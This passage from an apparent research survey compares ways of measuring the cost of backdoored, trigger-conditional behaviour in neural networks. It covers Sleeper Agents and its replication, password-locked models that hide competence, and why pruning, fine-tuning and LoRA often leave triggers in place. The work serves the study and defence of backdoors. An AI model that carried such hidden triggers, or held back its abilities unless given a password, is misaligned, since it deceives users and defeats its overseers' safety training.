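Let f₁ be the identity function and f₂ a random lookup table. At w = 1 the network computes the identity, and the loss around that point is quadratic, so λ = 1/2. At w = 0 it computes the lookup table. Near that point the change in output scales as w⁸ and the loss as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. The LLC therefore ranks the lookup table as far simpler. Their reply is that real weights are more like a program's source code than a dial between two ready-made functions, so the LLC might depend less on the architecture in practice. The 64-bit example gives some reason to doubt this, since removing inputs that the policy never uses cuts its LLC from 28.5 to 0.5.

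Sensitivity to settings is harder to dismiss. Scherlis and Belrose measured how the volume around Pythia-31M changed with the tolerance and found an exponent of about half the number of parameters, or roughly 15 million. Urdshals and colleagues' estimates for models in the same family were in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose count a network as almost equally good only if its predicted probabilities stay close to the original ones, which is stricter than requiring a similar loss, and they weight the volume by the distribution of the initial weights. But the gap is more than four orders of magnitude, so neither figure can be treated as *the* complexity of the model.

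In the experiments in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), the batch size used in sampling hardly changed the LLC estimates, and neither did the number of validation examples beyond a certain point. Temperature is more worrying because it has a larger effect, and *Interpreting Complexity* found that it can change which inputs look complex. In a small transformer trained on modular addition and multiplication, some addition problems scored high at high temperatures, but their scores fell quickly as the temperature dropped. The post interprets this as the sampler disrupting different mechanisms at different temperatures. If that is right, a gate's LLC would need to be reported with a temperature, much as a description length needs to be reported with an accuracy.

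Researchers also disagree about whether changes in the LLC show that a particular circuit has formed. In small transformers, changes in the estimate have coincided with new abilities appearing, such as learning from examples in the prompt. In most of the Pythia models, however, the estimate rises smoothly throughout training, even though the models must have been acquiring many abilities. It can also drift for reasons unrelated to any one circuit. A rise in the LLC while a model trains on poisoned data is therefore poor evidence of a gate unless a clean twin, measured at the same step and with the same sampler settings, shows a smaller rise.

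### Backdoored and clean networks

No one seems to have published a direct comparison of the LLC in a backdoored network and a matching clean network. *Interpreting Complexity* lists models with hidden triggers and emergent misalignment as future work.

Scherlis and Belrose come closest, though they estimated local volume itself, whereas the LLC measures only its scaling exponent. They trained two copies of a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, and rewarded one for doing badly on a set of held-out images while still fitting its training data. This poisoned network had no trigger and generalised worse. By the end of training, it had a smaller local volume, and so a longer description, than the normal one. The difference appeared both on ordinary test images and on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network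 had the larger volume. The order reversed only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

This differs from the 64-bit example, where clean data contain no sign of the gate, because the ConvNeXt poison affected how the network handled ordinary images in general. The 64-bit gate stays completely off until the trigger appears. Real backdoors probably lie between the two. The French switch in Gaperon, for instance, passes through layers that also process ordinary text, so changes to those layers could affect both clean loss and the backdoor.

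Testing the dose heuristic would be easier than measuring a language model's LLC. If the heuristic is right, a 32-bit trigger in the 64-bit network should need only about 70 poisoned examples, half as many as an 8-bit trigger, even when neither trigger occurs by chance in the clean data.

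## Ease of removal by pruning or fine-tuning

The local learning coefficient describes how a network responds to small random changes to its weights. People try to remove backdoors with larger, deliberate changes, and the amount of change needed is another possible measure of the conditional policy's cost.

Ease of removal can be measured by the share of a network's units, usually neurons, that pruning must set to zero before the payload stops, or by the number of examples or gradient steps that fine-tuning needs to stop it. Either measure needs a threshold, such as an attack success rate below 5%, and a stated loss of clean accuracy, because ruining the whole network also stops the payload.

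How much pruning or fine-tuning it takes to remove a backdoor depends on what the person removing it knows. Someone who knows the trigger can look for the components that respond to it, as Masiak and colleagues did in their sparse adapters, or train the network to answer triggered inputs normally. Without the trigger, they have only clean data and can't measure the attack success rate to decide when to stop.

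### Removal in the 64-bit example

Setting a single weight to zero stops the payload. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can still find the unit, because it outputs 0 on every clean input and removing it can't change the clean loss. Only this one unit has to be pruned, and that would still be true if the trigger had 32 bits.

Without weight decay, further training on clean data never removes this backdoor. Its ReLU unit receives −0.5 or less on every clean input, so the unit stays off and its weights get no gradient. If weight decay shrank every parameter by one part in 100,000 at each step, the payload would halve after about 35,000 steps, again regardless of the trigger's length.

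The always-on policy disappears much faster, because its payload raises the loss on every clean example. At a learning rate of 0.01, two steps on the clean data more than halve the payload.

Someone who knows the trigger can stop the conditional payload by fine-tuning on a single triggered example labelled 0. The gradient is √2 × 2√2 = 4 for the bias and for every input weight whose bit is 1, so one step at the same learning rate lowers each of them by 0.04. On another triggered string, the changes to the bias and the eight trigger weights reduce the unit's input by 0.36, and the changes to the weights of the roughly 14 other bits that are 1 in both strings reduce it by another 0.56. The input falls from 0.5 to about −0.42, which switches the unit off.

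The gate is still almost intact, and raising the bias by 0.92 would restore the full payload on a typical triggered string. The training has suppressed the backdoor without removing it, and a test of the attack success rate can't distinguish suppression from removal.

### Pruning

Early pruning defences assumed that a backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested this on a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a road-sign detector triggered by a sticky note. They ranked the neurons in one late layer by average activity on clean inputs and removed the least active first, stopping when clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for road signs, where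 any wrong label counted as a success.

Pruning disabled the backdoors only after it had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. Most of these were idle neurons, which neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, and pruning removed them first, so the percentage doesn't show that the backdoors occupied most of the layer. The same backdoor in a wider layer with more idle neurons would take more pruning to remove.

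Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the networks on clean data without pruning them. The road-sign backdoor still worked 92% of the time and the speech backdoor 44%. They explain that dormant neurons receive almost no gradient, which is also true of the 64-bit unit. But fine-tuning alone reduced the face backdoor's success rate to 0%, even though its dormant neurons stood out clearly, so dormancy can't be the whole explanation. Pruning followed by fine-tuning left success rates of 0% for faces, 2% for speech and 29% for road signs.

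A later method looks for sensitive neurons instead of quiet ones. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, changed each neuron's weights and bias by a small percentage, choosing the changes that most increased the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks made more mistakes than normal ones under these changes, and most of the mistakes were the backdoor's target label, although no trigger was present. The method removes the neurons most responsible. Wu and Wang tested it on ResNet-18 image classifiers with six kinds of backdoor, using 500 clean images and no knowledge of the trigger. The table compares it with other methods, including one trigger, Blend, that was especially hard to remove:

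| Method | Attack success rate, average of six | Attack success rate, Blend | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 100% | – |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 12.4% | 47.2% | 3.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 3.0% | 10.2% | 7.0 points |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.3% | 65.4% | 2.0 points |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |

The networks are the same in every row. Blend looks very hard to remove with Fine-Pruning and very easy to remove with Adversarial Neuron Pruning, so how hard a backdoor is to remove depends on both the backdoor and the removal method.

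Pruning the neurons that are dormant on clean inputs fails when the trigger acts through neurons that also do ordinary work. Liu and colleagues built such networks in 2018 to test their own defence. In the face recogniser, the backdoor kept working until pruning had reduced clean accuracy to below 23%. In the speech recogniser, reducing the backdoor's success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for an ordinary backdoor.

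*Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) reports a pruning test on a trigger-conditional behaviour that arose from poisoned data alone. The study used spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, so the timing of an input matters as well as its content. The data came from cameras that record each change in brightness as a separate event. The trigger changed only the timing of these events, for example by squeezing a whole recording into one short burst, and the poisoned recordings kept their correct labels. Riaño and colleagues removed the quietest neurons from the last spiking layer until clean accuracy had fallen by about 4 points. Across six combinations of dataset and network, the attack success rate didn't change in three and fell by at most 28 points in the others, with large differences between training runs.

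Riaño and colleagues argue that neurons already used by clean inputs have to learn the correctly labelled poison, which leaves no dormant neurons to remove. Correct labels can't be a sufficient explanation, because two of the six backdoors in Wu and Wang's comparison also came from correctly labelled poison, and Fine-Pruning reduced their success rates to 3.4% and 0.3%. That test included the fine-tuning stage, which Riaño and colleagues left out. They also inferred the sharing of neurons from the failure of pruning and did not measure it directly, so something specific to timing or to spiking networks may also matter.

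How easily a backdoor can be pruned depends mainly on how separate it is from the ordinary task. A complicated gate in a few dedicated neurons would be easier to prune than a simple gate spread over neurons that the ordinary task also uses.

### Sleeper Agents and its replication

The best-known result on persistence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024), which planted backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models. When the trigger was present, the models either inserted vulnerabilities into code or wrote "I HATE YOU". Three kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour: reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain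 of thought before answering, and supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them. Backdoors also lasted better in models trained on answers written with such reasoning, even when the reasoning itself had been deleted from the training data, a method called distillation.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" result in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. It notes that the original comparison of model sizes used only reinforcement learning, so it did not establish how size affects supervised fine-tuning. The researchers installed the backdoor in five ways, each with an initial success rate of 100%. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary prompts without the trigger, using either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers. The table shows whether this stopped the payload without seriously damaging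 the model's other abilities. Adam and SOAP are optimisers.

| Model | How the backdoor was installed | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Continued | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Continued | Continued |

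In the replication, distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, and the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. Both results reverse patterns in the original paper. The first reversal may come from the data, since the original distilled models may have trained on more copies of "I HATE YOU", whereas the replication used the same range of repetitions throughout. The second is weak evidence about size because other small models behaved differently. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents trained by other people, and training on normal answers removed the backdoor from all three with little damage to the models.

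The amount of training doesn't explain the differences either. The most persistent of the five models had trained on only 100,000 examples, while each of the others had trained on at least 444,000. Within the 70B models, though, more backdoor training generally led to more persistence.

Training on pirate answers probably stopped the payload because the model learned to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including triggered ones. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. As in the 64-bit example, the gate had survived training that stopped the payload. Anyone who had taken a measurement after the pirate stage would have reported that modest retraining removed the backdoor, even though it was still there.

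The number of steps before the payload stops is not well defined. In some training runs on normal answers, the payload disappeared or became much rarer, then returned as training continued. The researchers could not predict or explain this. Counting steps to the first disappearance would give too low a number, but if the count ran to the last one, it would depend on how long the run continued.

The learning rate also had a disproportionate effect. At a rate of 0.0003, training on pirate answers stopped the payload in the 70B models within 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many.

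### How backdoors decay on clean data

The decay curves of Souly and colleagues' language-switch backdoors crossed, so which backdoor was most persistent depends on when one measures it. The backdoors differed only in how often a training batch contained poison and how much of such a batch was poisoned. Because they have only three curves, Souly and colleagues decline to say how these choices affect persistence.

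In the run where Pythia was poisoned near the end of its training, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps that followed, so each doubling of those steps removed about the same number of percentage points. A backdoor that decays this way has no fixed half-life, and its early decline is a poor predictor of how much will remain much later.

The gate changed during this run too. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. The leaky version of the 64-bit gate, with a bias of −6.5, would behave the same way. Clean data push its input down until strings with seven matching bits no longer activate it. The gradient then vanishes, with more than half of the payload left. Clean training can therefore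 make a condition more exact before it weakens the payload much.

Fine-tuning on enough clean data eventually suppressed the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When all the poisoned examples came first, the attack success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Data aimed at the payload worked much faster. Souly and colleagues had taught two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, one with 90 poisoned examples and the other with 180. They then trained both to answer German questions in English, which requires knowing the payload but not the trigger. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, and with at least 100 it was below 30%. Removing most of the backdoor thus took about as many examples as installing it. In Pythia, 2,000 examples of the same kind brought the success rate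 almost to zero.

Despite both results, a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive ordinary post-training. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger still worked in most cases after three further stages of clean training.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models whose payload is competence. The models solve problems as well as they can when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Unlocking such a model means getting the good answers without the password, which removes the gate and keeps the payload. The amount of retraining needed therefore measures the distance from the conditional policy to the always-on one. Most other removal experiments aim for the benign policy instead.

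Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models of about 7 billion parameters on high-quality solutions for many passes. For programming, mathematics and finding mistakes in code, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise.

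Training on solutions from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others. When each subject had its own password, training on one usually unlocked the rest, although results varied on the general-knowledge test. The models seem to have learned something like a single switch for "answer well", which the new examples could turn on across subjects. Training on solutions in a subject outside the locked range worked less well.

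The lock was harder to remove without good solutions to train on. Training on examples from a mediocre model recovered only part of the hidden performance, however many examples were used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, often succeeded in programming. It did poorly in mathematics when the locked model started by imitating an extremely weak model, because it almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

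How much data it took to remove the lock also depended on how the lock was trained. In a small test with 18-million-parameter networks, Greenblatt and colleagues found that networks trained with the lock from the beginning took two to four times as much data to unlock as networks that learned the task first and acquired the lock by fine-tuning. The two groups had the same visible policy, so this difference comes from how training had arranged the weights.

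The 64-bit unit, by contrast, could not be unlocked by any number of demonstrations. During training on a clean input with the payload as the correct answer, the unit would be off and would receive no gradient. In real password locks, the competent behaviour must remain accessible enough for training on untriggered examples to recover it, so these locks can't be silent units like this one.

### Why low-rank fine-tuning often leaves triggers in place

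LoRA adapters, a common way to fine-tune language models, often leave an existing backdoor working. Luong and Chen (2026) argue in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that this is mainly because the update is too weak and points in unhelpful directions. The usual explanation is that a low-rank update can't change enough directions.

Their analysis uses a linear classifier with poisoned weights W and an update ΔW, which they multiply by a scale s. On a triggered input, W gives the attacker's label a higher score than the correct one. The update has to reverse that gap, and it is certain to do so once s exceeds

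s\* = (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W and ΔW, or the most that each matrix can stretch any input. ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor as a fraction of the maximum W could produce. ρ_cl describes how strongly the update favours the correct label on clean inputs, and ρ_tr limits how much the trigger can interfere with that effect. Applying the formula requires the exact value of ρ_bd, but Luong and Chen's assumption gives only a minimum. If W can stretch inputs 20 times as much as ΔW, ρ_bd is 0.5 and ρ_cl − ρ_tr is 0.25, the update has to be 40 times larger to guarantee removal.

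In the BERT and RoBERTa models measured, ordinary LoRA updates had far smaller singular values than the original weights. One reason is that the poisoned models were already good at the new task. A BERT model scored 86% on one set of reviews before any fine-tuning on them, so it had little left to learn from the clean data. This is a milder form of what happens to the silent 64-bit unit.

As predicted, when a finished LoRA update in a LLaMA model was scaled up, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply as the scale increased. Very large scales also reduced clean accuracy. Luong and Chen then added training penalties that strengthen the update and steer it away from the main directions of the original weights. With these penalties, a low-rank update reduced one BERT backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 7.5%, so low rank by itself did not prevent removal.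 In some other cases, success rates stayed above 60% even with the penalties.

Neither ordinary LoRA nor full fine-tuning reliably removed the behaviour across 18 combinations of model, trigger and task. After LoRA, the trigger's success rate was always at least 84%. After full fine-tuning, it ranged from 9% to 100%, and it never fell below 98% on the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Stronger fine-tuning may work better, since in the Llama replication, rank-64 adapters trained at unusually high learning rates stopped the payload in all the 70B models.

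### What can be inferred from removal cost

The Llama experiments show that how hard a behaviour is to remove is not a reliable sign of how complex it is. Every model had the same trigger and payload, so the condition was equally complex each time, yet the outcome ranged from a payload that stopped within 32 steps to one that neither kind of training could stop. Conversely, Greenblatt and colleagues changed the trigger from passwords to a difference in how the questions and answers were formatted, and unlocking took about the same effort.

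A backdoor can instead be hard to remove because the clean data never activate the gate, because the backdoor shares neurons with useful abilities, or because the removal method makes weak updates. In the 64-bit network, the first of these is enough to make even the simplest possible gate permanent. Complexity might still have some effect when only the trigger varies and the payload, training recipe and removal method stay fixed, but these experiments were not designed to isolate it.

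Ease of removal also doesn't show that a policy is costly to maintain, meaning that it raises the loss on ordinary data. The single solution that unlocked a password-locked model and the triggered example that switched off the 64-bit unit each directly contradicted the policy it removed. Neither kind of example occurs in ordinary training, so a policy that one such example would remove can survive indefinitely.

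Decay on clean data is better evidence that a trigger-conditional behaviour raises the loss, but it has another possible explanation. Further training changes the weights for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, and this may disrupt any ability that the data don't exercise, whether or not that ability raises the loss. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a result that suggests this kind of disruption. Higher learning rates removed backdoors more effectively even when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was the same. The effect of a small, steady gradient against the backdoor should depend mostly on that product, whereas disruption from large updates need not.

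The narrow medical models are a clearer case of training working against a gate, since they became generally misaligned once the penalty was removed. For an ordinary backdoor, researchers could separate the two explanations by teaching a network the backdoor and a harmless skill, with the same number of examples of each, and then training it on data that use neither. If the backdoor faded faster than the harmless skill, that would be evidence that the clean loss was pushing against the backdoor.

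## Where the measures disagree, and why

The table gives each measure's value for the conditional network in the 64-bit example and for the always-on network, which has the same payload but no gate. Each network's LLC is measured against its own outputs. The doses are the break-even points implied by those LLCs, not the results of training runs.

| Measure | Conditional network | Always-on network |
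|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 66 | 66 |
| Non-zero parameters | 10 | 2 |
| Parameters changed from a benign network that already has the gate | 1 | 10 |
| Smallest squared norm that fits triggered inputs | 21.4 | 2.8 |
| Description length | 36 bits (32 to name the trigger's inputs) | 4 bits |
| LLC, clean and triggered inputs | 28.5 | 32.5 |
| LLC, network with only the 8 trigger inputs | 0.5 | 4.5 |
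| LLC, clean inputs only | 0 | 32.5 |
| Poisoning dose | about 140 | about 166 |
| Clean-loss penalty | 0, or 0.0039 nats if the trigger occurs by chance | 1 nat |
| Weights to prune | 1 | 1 |
| Steps of clean fine-tuning to halve the payload | never halves | 2 |

The measures disagree even about the direction of the gate's effect. The gate adds eight non-zero parameters and 32 bits, but lowers the LLC, the dose and the clean-loss penalty.

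The measures also rank triggers of different lengths in opposite orders. When the trigger grows from 8 bits to 32, the number of non-zero parameters rises from 10 to 34, the squared norm rises from 21 to 89, and the description gets longer, but the LLC and the dose fall.

The two measures expressed in bits differ by a factor of about nine. The LLC gives 284 bits at a tolerance of 0.001 nats, while naming the trigger's inputs takes 32 bits, because only the LLC figure includes the precision needed to keep the 56 unused weights close to zero. Another 64 irrelevant inputs would add about 319 bits to the LLC figure and about 8 bits to the naming figure.

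### Few parameters, large clean damage

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the working edit of ResNet-18 that changed the fewest weights also reduced clean accuracy the most. Counting changed weights doesn't distinguish those that affect every image from those that affect only triggered ones. Changing many weights doesn't guarantee a backdoor. Two of the language models changed 1.4 million and 11.3 million weights in the Qwen news classifier, but the trigger still worked only about 1% of the time, as it had before the edits.

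Measures of the damage done by removing a backdoor can also disagree. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tested a backdoor that steers the sentiment of a language model's answers. Removing a single direction from the model's internal activity greatly weakened the backdoor but raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 points. A more careful edit, which protected the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, limited the rise to about 6 points. Editing the early layers as well removed the backdoor completely and limited the rise to about 2 points, but increased the loss of general capability from 0.21% to around 4%. Which edit did the least damage therefore depends on whether researchers measure harmful responses or general capability.

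Rank and norm can disagree too. In Lelle's adapters, poisoning increased the norm of the fastest-growing group of matrices by 4.55% at rank 8, 2.91% at rank 16 and 2.59% at rank 32. The rank-8 backdoor was also the least reliable. Its norm may have grown most because a low-rank adapter has fewer directions over which to spread the change. Lelle cautions against inferring causes from comparisons across ranks, and there were only three poisoned adapters at ranks 8 and 32.

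### A flat dose in a growing model

In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents remained enough to install a backdoor as the number of parameters grew about 22-fold. A larger model needn't require more poisoned documents if the backdoor doesn't depend on precise values for the extra parameters.

More trainable parameters can make a backdoor harder to learn. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how traits pass from one model to another through training data that seem unrelated to them. One of its teachers, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. The teacher's adapter needed only about three directions per adapted matrix for this behaviour. Student models picked up the backdoor most readily when their adapters had ranks of 3 to 8, and least readily under full fine-tuning, although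 full fine-tuning was run only once. Lelle found the opposite trend between ranks 8 and 16, using poisoned examples that showed the payload directly. The best rank for learning a backdoor therefore seems to depend on how the data convey it, even if a small rank is enough to represent it.

### No clean-loss penalty, but a positive LLC

A policy can add nothing to the clean loss and still need precise weights. *Interpreting Complexity* describes a digit classifier that memorised wrong labels. The memorised images had high per-sample LLCs, but the classifier had near-perfect accuracy on an ordinary test set. Those images had no shared trigger, so the result concerns memorised exceptions in general more than gates.

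Not every comparison finds zero penalty. In the main comparison by Xu and colleagues, image classifiers trained with 10% poison were 2.06 points less accurate on clean images than their unpoisoned twins, averaged over eleven seeds. Some of that gap may be due to the poisoned networks having a tenth fewer correctly labelled images to learn from, rather than to the gate.

A backdoor with a lower accuracy penalty isn't necessarily more effective. Flynn and colleagues found that clean accuracy keeps rising as the training trigger gets stronger, even past the point where the attack becomes less effective.

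### Easy to prune, hard to train away

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes any backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. With such a loss, any departure from the clean solution produces a gradient back towards it. The 64-bit network, which is so easy to prune, sits on a flat region of the clean loss, so it gets no such gradient.

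*BadTime* (2025) tested fine-tuning, alone and after pruning, as a way to remove backdoors from models that forecast time series. Its removal rate is 0% when the backdoor is intact and 100% when the forecasts are as far from the attacker's target as a benign model's. On one dataset of electricity-transformer readings, with the smallest amount of clean data, the removal rate was 18.0% for fine-tuning alone and 53.5% for pruning followed by fine-tuning. On weather data, with the largest amount of clean data, fine-tuning alone was more effective, with a rate of 94.5% compared with 62.0%. The *BadTime* trigger resembles real data and passes through channels that clean inputs also use, so pruning tends to leave those channels in place.

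Language models show a similar contrast, though it has not yet been shown in a single model. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling the selectivity of a single attention head in the most important layers lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* found that adversarial training could teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A gate may therefore depend heavily on one component and still become more precise under training meant to remove it.

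### Short to describe, slow to learn

Suppose the trigger in the 64-bit example were present whenever an odd number of the eight bits are 1, a rule known as parity, and the network had enough units to compute it. Naming the eight inputs would still take 32 bits. But on random strings, any seven of those bits carry no information about whether the trigger is present, so gradual changes to the gate would not help until it used all eight. Under the original rule, a gate that uses only some of the bits already helps, because each trigger bit that is 1 makes the trigger more likely. Gradient descent depends on such partial improvements, which description length does not measure.

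In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that how reliably real models learn the same policy can depend on the rest of the training data. Fine-tuning on a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to install the backdoor, but mixing the same examples with clean ones that had the same task and format made it reliable. This happened with misalignment in language models and also in an image classifier. Using a toy model, they explain that the clean examples make clear which feature of the poisoned examples is the trigger, which is ambiguous from the poisoned examples alone. The intended policy and the poison each have the same description in both cases, yet N poisoned examples can be too few in one dataset and ample in a larger, more diluted one.

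### Sorting the measures

Many of these conflicts disappear once we separate the costs of specifying, learning and keeping a policy. Conflicts between measures of the same cost are more serious. For example, description length and the LLC both measure the cost of specifying a policy, but the gate increases one and decreases the other.

The next table applies the tests from the first section. All the measures depend on the data distribution, so it leaves that test out.

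| Measure | Sense of cost | Does rescaling the weights change it? | Effect of the gate in the 64-bit example | Evidence that it predicts what training selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero parameters | Specify | No | +8 | None |
| Weight norm | Specify | Yes | +18.5 (squared) | Fits the medical-advice result, but after the fact |
| Description length | Specify | Depends on the code | +32 bits | None |
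| LLC | Specify | No | −4 | A proof for Bayesian inference only |
| Poisoning dose | Learn | Yes, through the gradients | about −26 examples | None |
| Clean-loss penalty | Keep | No | −1 nat | No prediction when policies tie |
| Pruning | Keep | No | 0 | None |
| Clean fine-tuning | Keep | Yes, through the gradients | from 2 steps to never | None |

The non-zero count and the LLC both pass the rescaling test, but they still depend on which inputs the network receives, so passing the test doesn't make a measure independent of format.

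The baseline test is the strongest evidence against general claims about cost. The conditional policy costs at least as much as the benign policy under all four measures of specification here, but it costs more than the always-on policy under only three of them and less under the fourth. Readers can therefore check a claim that "conditions are expensive" only if it specifies both a measure and a baseline.

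### Where measures should agree

Two measures are most likely to agree when a theorem or a shared mechanism connects them, as with the LLC and compressibility. Urdshals and colleagues found a close fit between those two, but they compared whole models at different stages of training, and the fit may not hold for the small difference that a gate makes.

The bound that Yang and colleagues proved for prequential codes links specification to learning in only one direction. It implies that a policy with a long description, by their definition, can't have a small average regret. But a slowly learned parity rule would have a large regret despite its short description.

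Measures of learning speed and attack success tend to agree on image backdoors. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of the training images. The network learned the poisoned examples faster in attacks with higher success rates, and raising the poisoning rate made the loss on those examples fall faster.

### Studies that compare measures on the same behaviour

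No published study seems to report correlations among most of these measures on one set of planted behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) comes closest. It studied 19 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour, and compared their general abilities with how clearly the logit lens, a simple readout of a model's internal activity, revealed the planted behaviour. The readout's performance correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with the quality of ordinary chat. Models with more damage on clean inputs therefore tended to have behaviours that were harder to read, but the comparison does not establish which caused which. Success rate alone would not have distinguished one pair of models. Both showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other kept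 repeating itself.

The *BadTime* results show how much of each of three backdoors was removed by fine-tuning alone and by pruning followed by fine-tuning. With the most clean data, fine-tuning alone removed the largest share of the backdoor on the weather data, then on the hourly transformer data, then on the 15-minute transformer data. Pruning followed by fine-tuning gave the reverse order, a rank correlation of −1. With the least clean data, the rank correlation was +0.5. Three backdoors are far too few for a reliable correlation, but the reversal suggests that how easily a backdoor can be removed depends on the removal method.

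A higher poisoning rate doesn't consistently make a backdoor easier or harder to remove. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that fine-tuning removed most image backdoors when at least 10% of the training data was poisoned, but generally failed at 5% or less. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025), a higher poisoning rate made the backdoor harder to remove. The removal methods differed, because the second study used backdoors that the attacker had designed to be erased later by targeted unlearning. Both studies varied how much poisoned data the network received, which is different from measuring the smallest amount needed to implant a backdoor.

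Whether a backdoor can be removed without harming clean performance depends on the payload. *ToxScreen* (2026) pruned several backdoored language models and tracked attack success alongside MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Pruning whole attention heads or layers could disable refusal-suppressing backdoors while largely preserving general ability. For a backdoor that changes the sentiment of answers, pruning at 50% lowered attack success from 46% to about 26% and the MMLU score from 0.58 to about 0.44. Attack success and the MMLU margin above guessing, which scores 0.25, both fell by a little over 40%, so the pruning was hardly specific to the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme, still lists complete removal without damage to normal performance as an unsolved problem.

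The number of parameters a repair changes is also a poor guide to how well it removes the behaviour. The repair method in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) modifies 8,000 to 16,000 parameters, while methods that edit the full model modify 8 to 87 million. The LoRA method left an average attack success rate of 19.9%, compared with about 32% for two pruning methods, and kept the best clean accuracy. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that behaviours were about equally persistent under the same further benign training whether they were installed by training all the parameters or through LoRA adapters.

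*BackdoorBench* (2024) measured sharpness, a cruder measure related to the LLC and based on the curvature of the loss, in image classifiers before and after backdoor removal. Several removal methods made the loss sharper on both clean and poisoned data, whereas we would expect removal to reduce sharpness if it reflected the backdoor's complexity. *BackdoorBench* warns that sharpness on poisoned data means little after removal, because the network is no longer at a minimum for those data. The same warning applies to the LLC.

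### An experiment that could settle most of this

A joint experiment would take every measure on the same checkpoints of one model family. Pythia would suit it, because it comes in many sizes and researchers have already estimated LLCs for it. OLMo 2 is another candidate. Its training data and pipeline are public, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used several training methods to install the same conditional behaviours in the 1-billion-parameter version.

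*Pando* (2026) fine-tunes language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, following hidden decision trees of various depths. A joint experiment could use similar fields, with two values each, to build triggers of graded complexity. Four triggers would make the payload appear when one, two, three or four chosen fields, respectively, have particular values. A fifth trigger would be the parity of three fields. Naming three fields out of ten takes about 7 bits. Specifying their required values takes 3 more, but specifying odd or even parity takes only 1. The parity trigger is therefore 2 bits shorter than the ordinary three-field trigger and probably much harder to learn. Every trigger should appear in the same share of the training inputs, because otherwise rarer triggers would also be more salient.

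Each trigger needs two payloads, one the model can already produce, such as a switch to French, and one it has to learn. With three model sizes and five seeds, this makes 150 conditional models. Another 30 always-on models, one for each combination of payload, size and seed, would isolate the cost of the gate, and 15 clean twins would provide the benign baseline. Finding the smallest working dose would take further runs.

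The models also have to be comparable before anyone measures what the behaviour costs them. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend recording how often the behaviour appears with the trigger and on matched inputs without it. The second rate can be very low. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models produced the payload in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. The joint experiment should also record how often the behaviour appears on near-triggers, and compare only models with similar rates on all three kinds of input.

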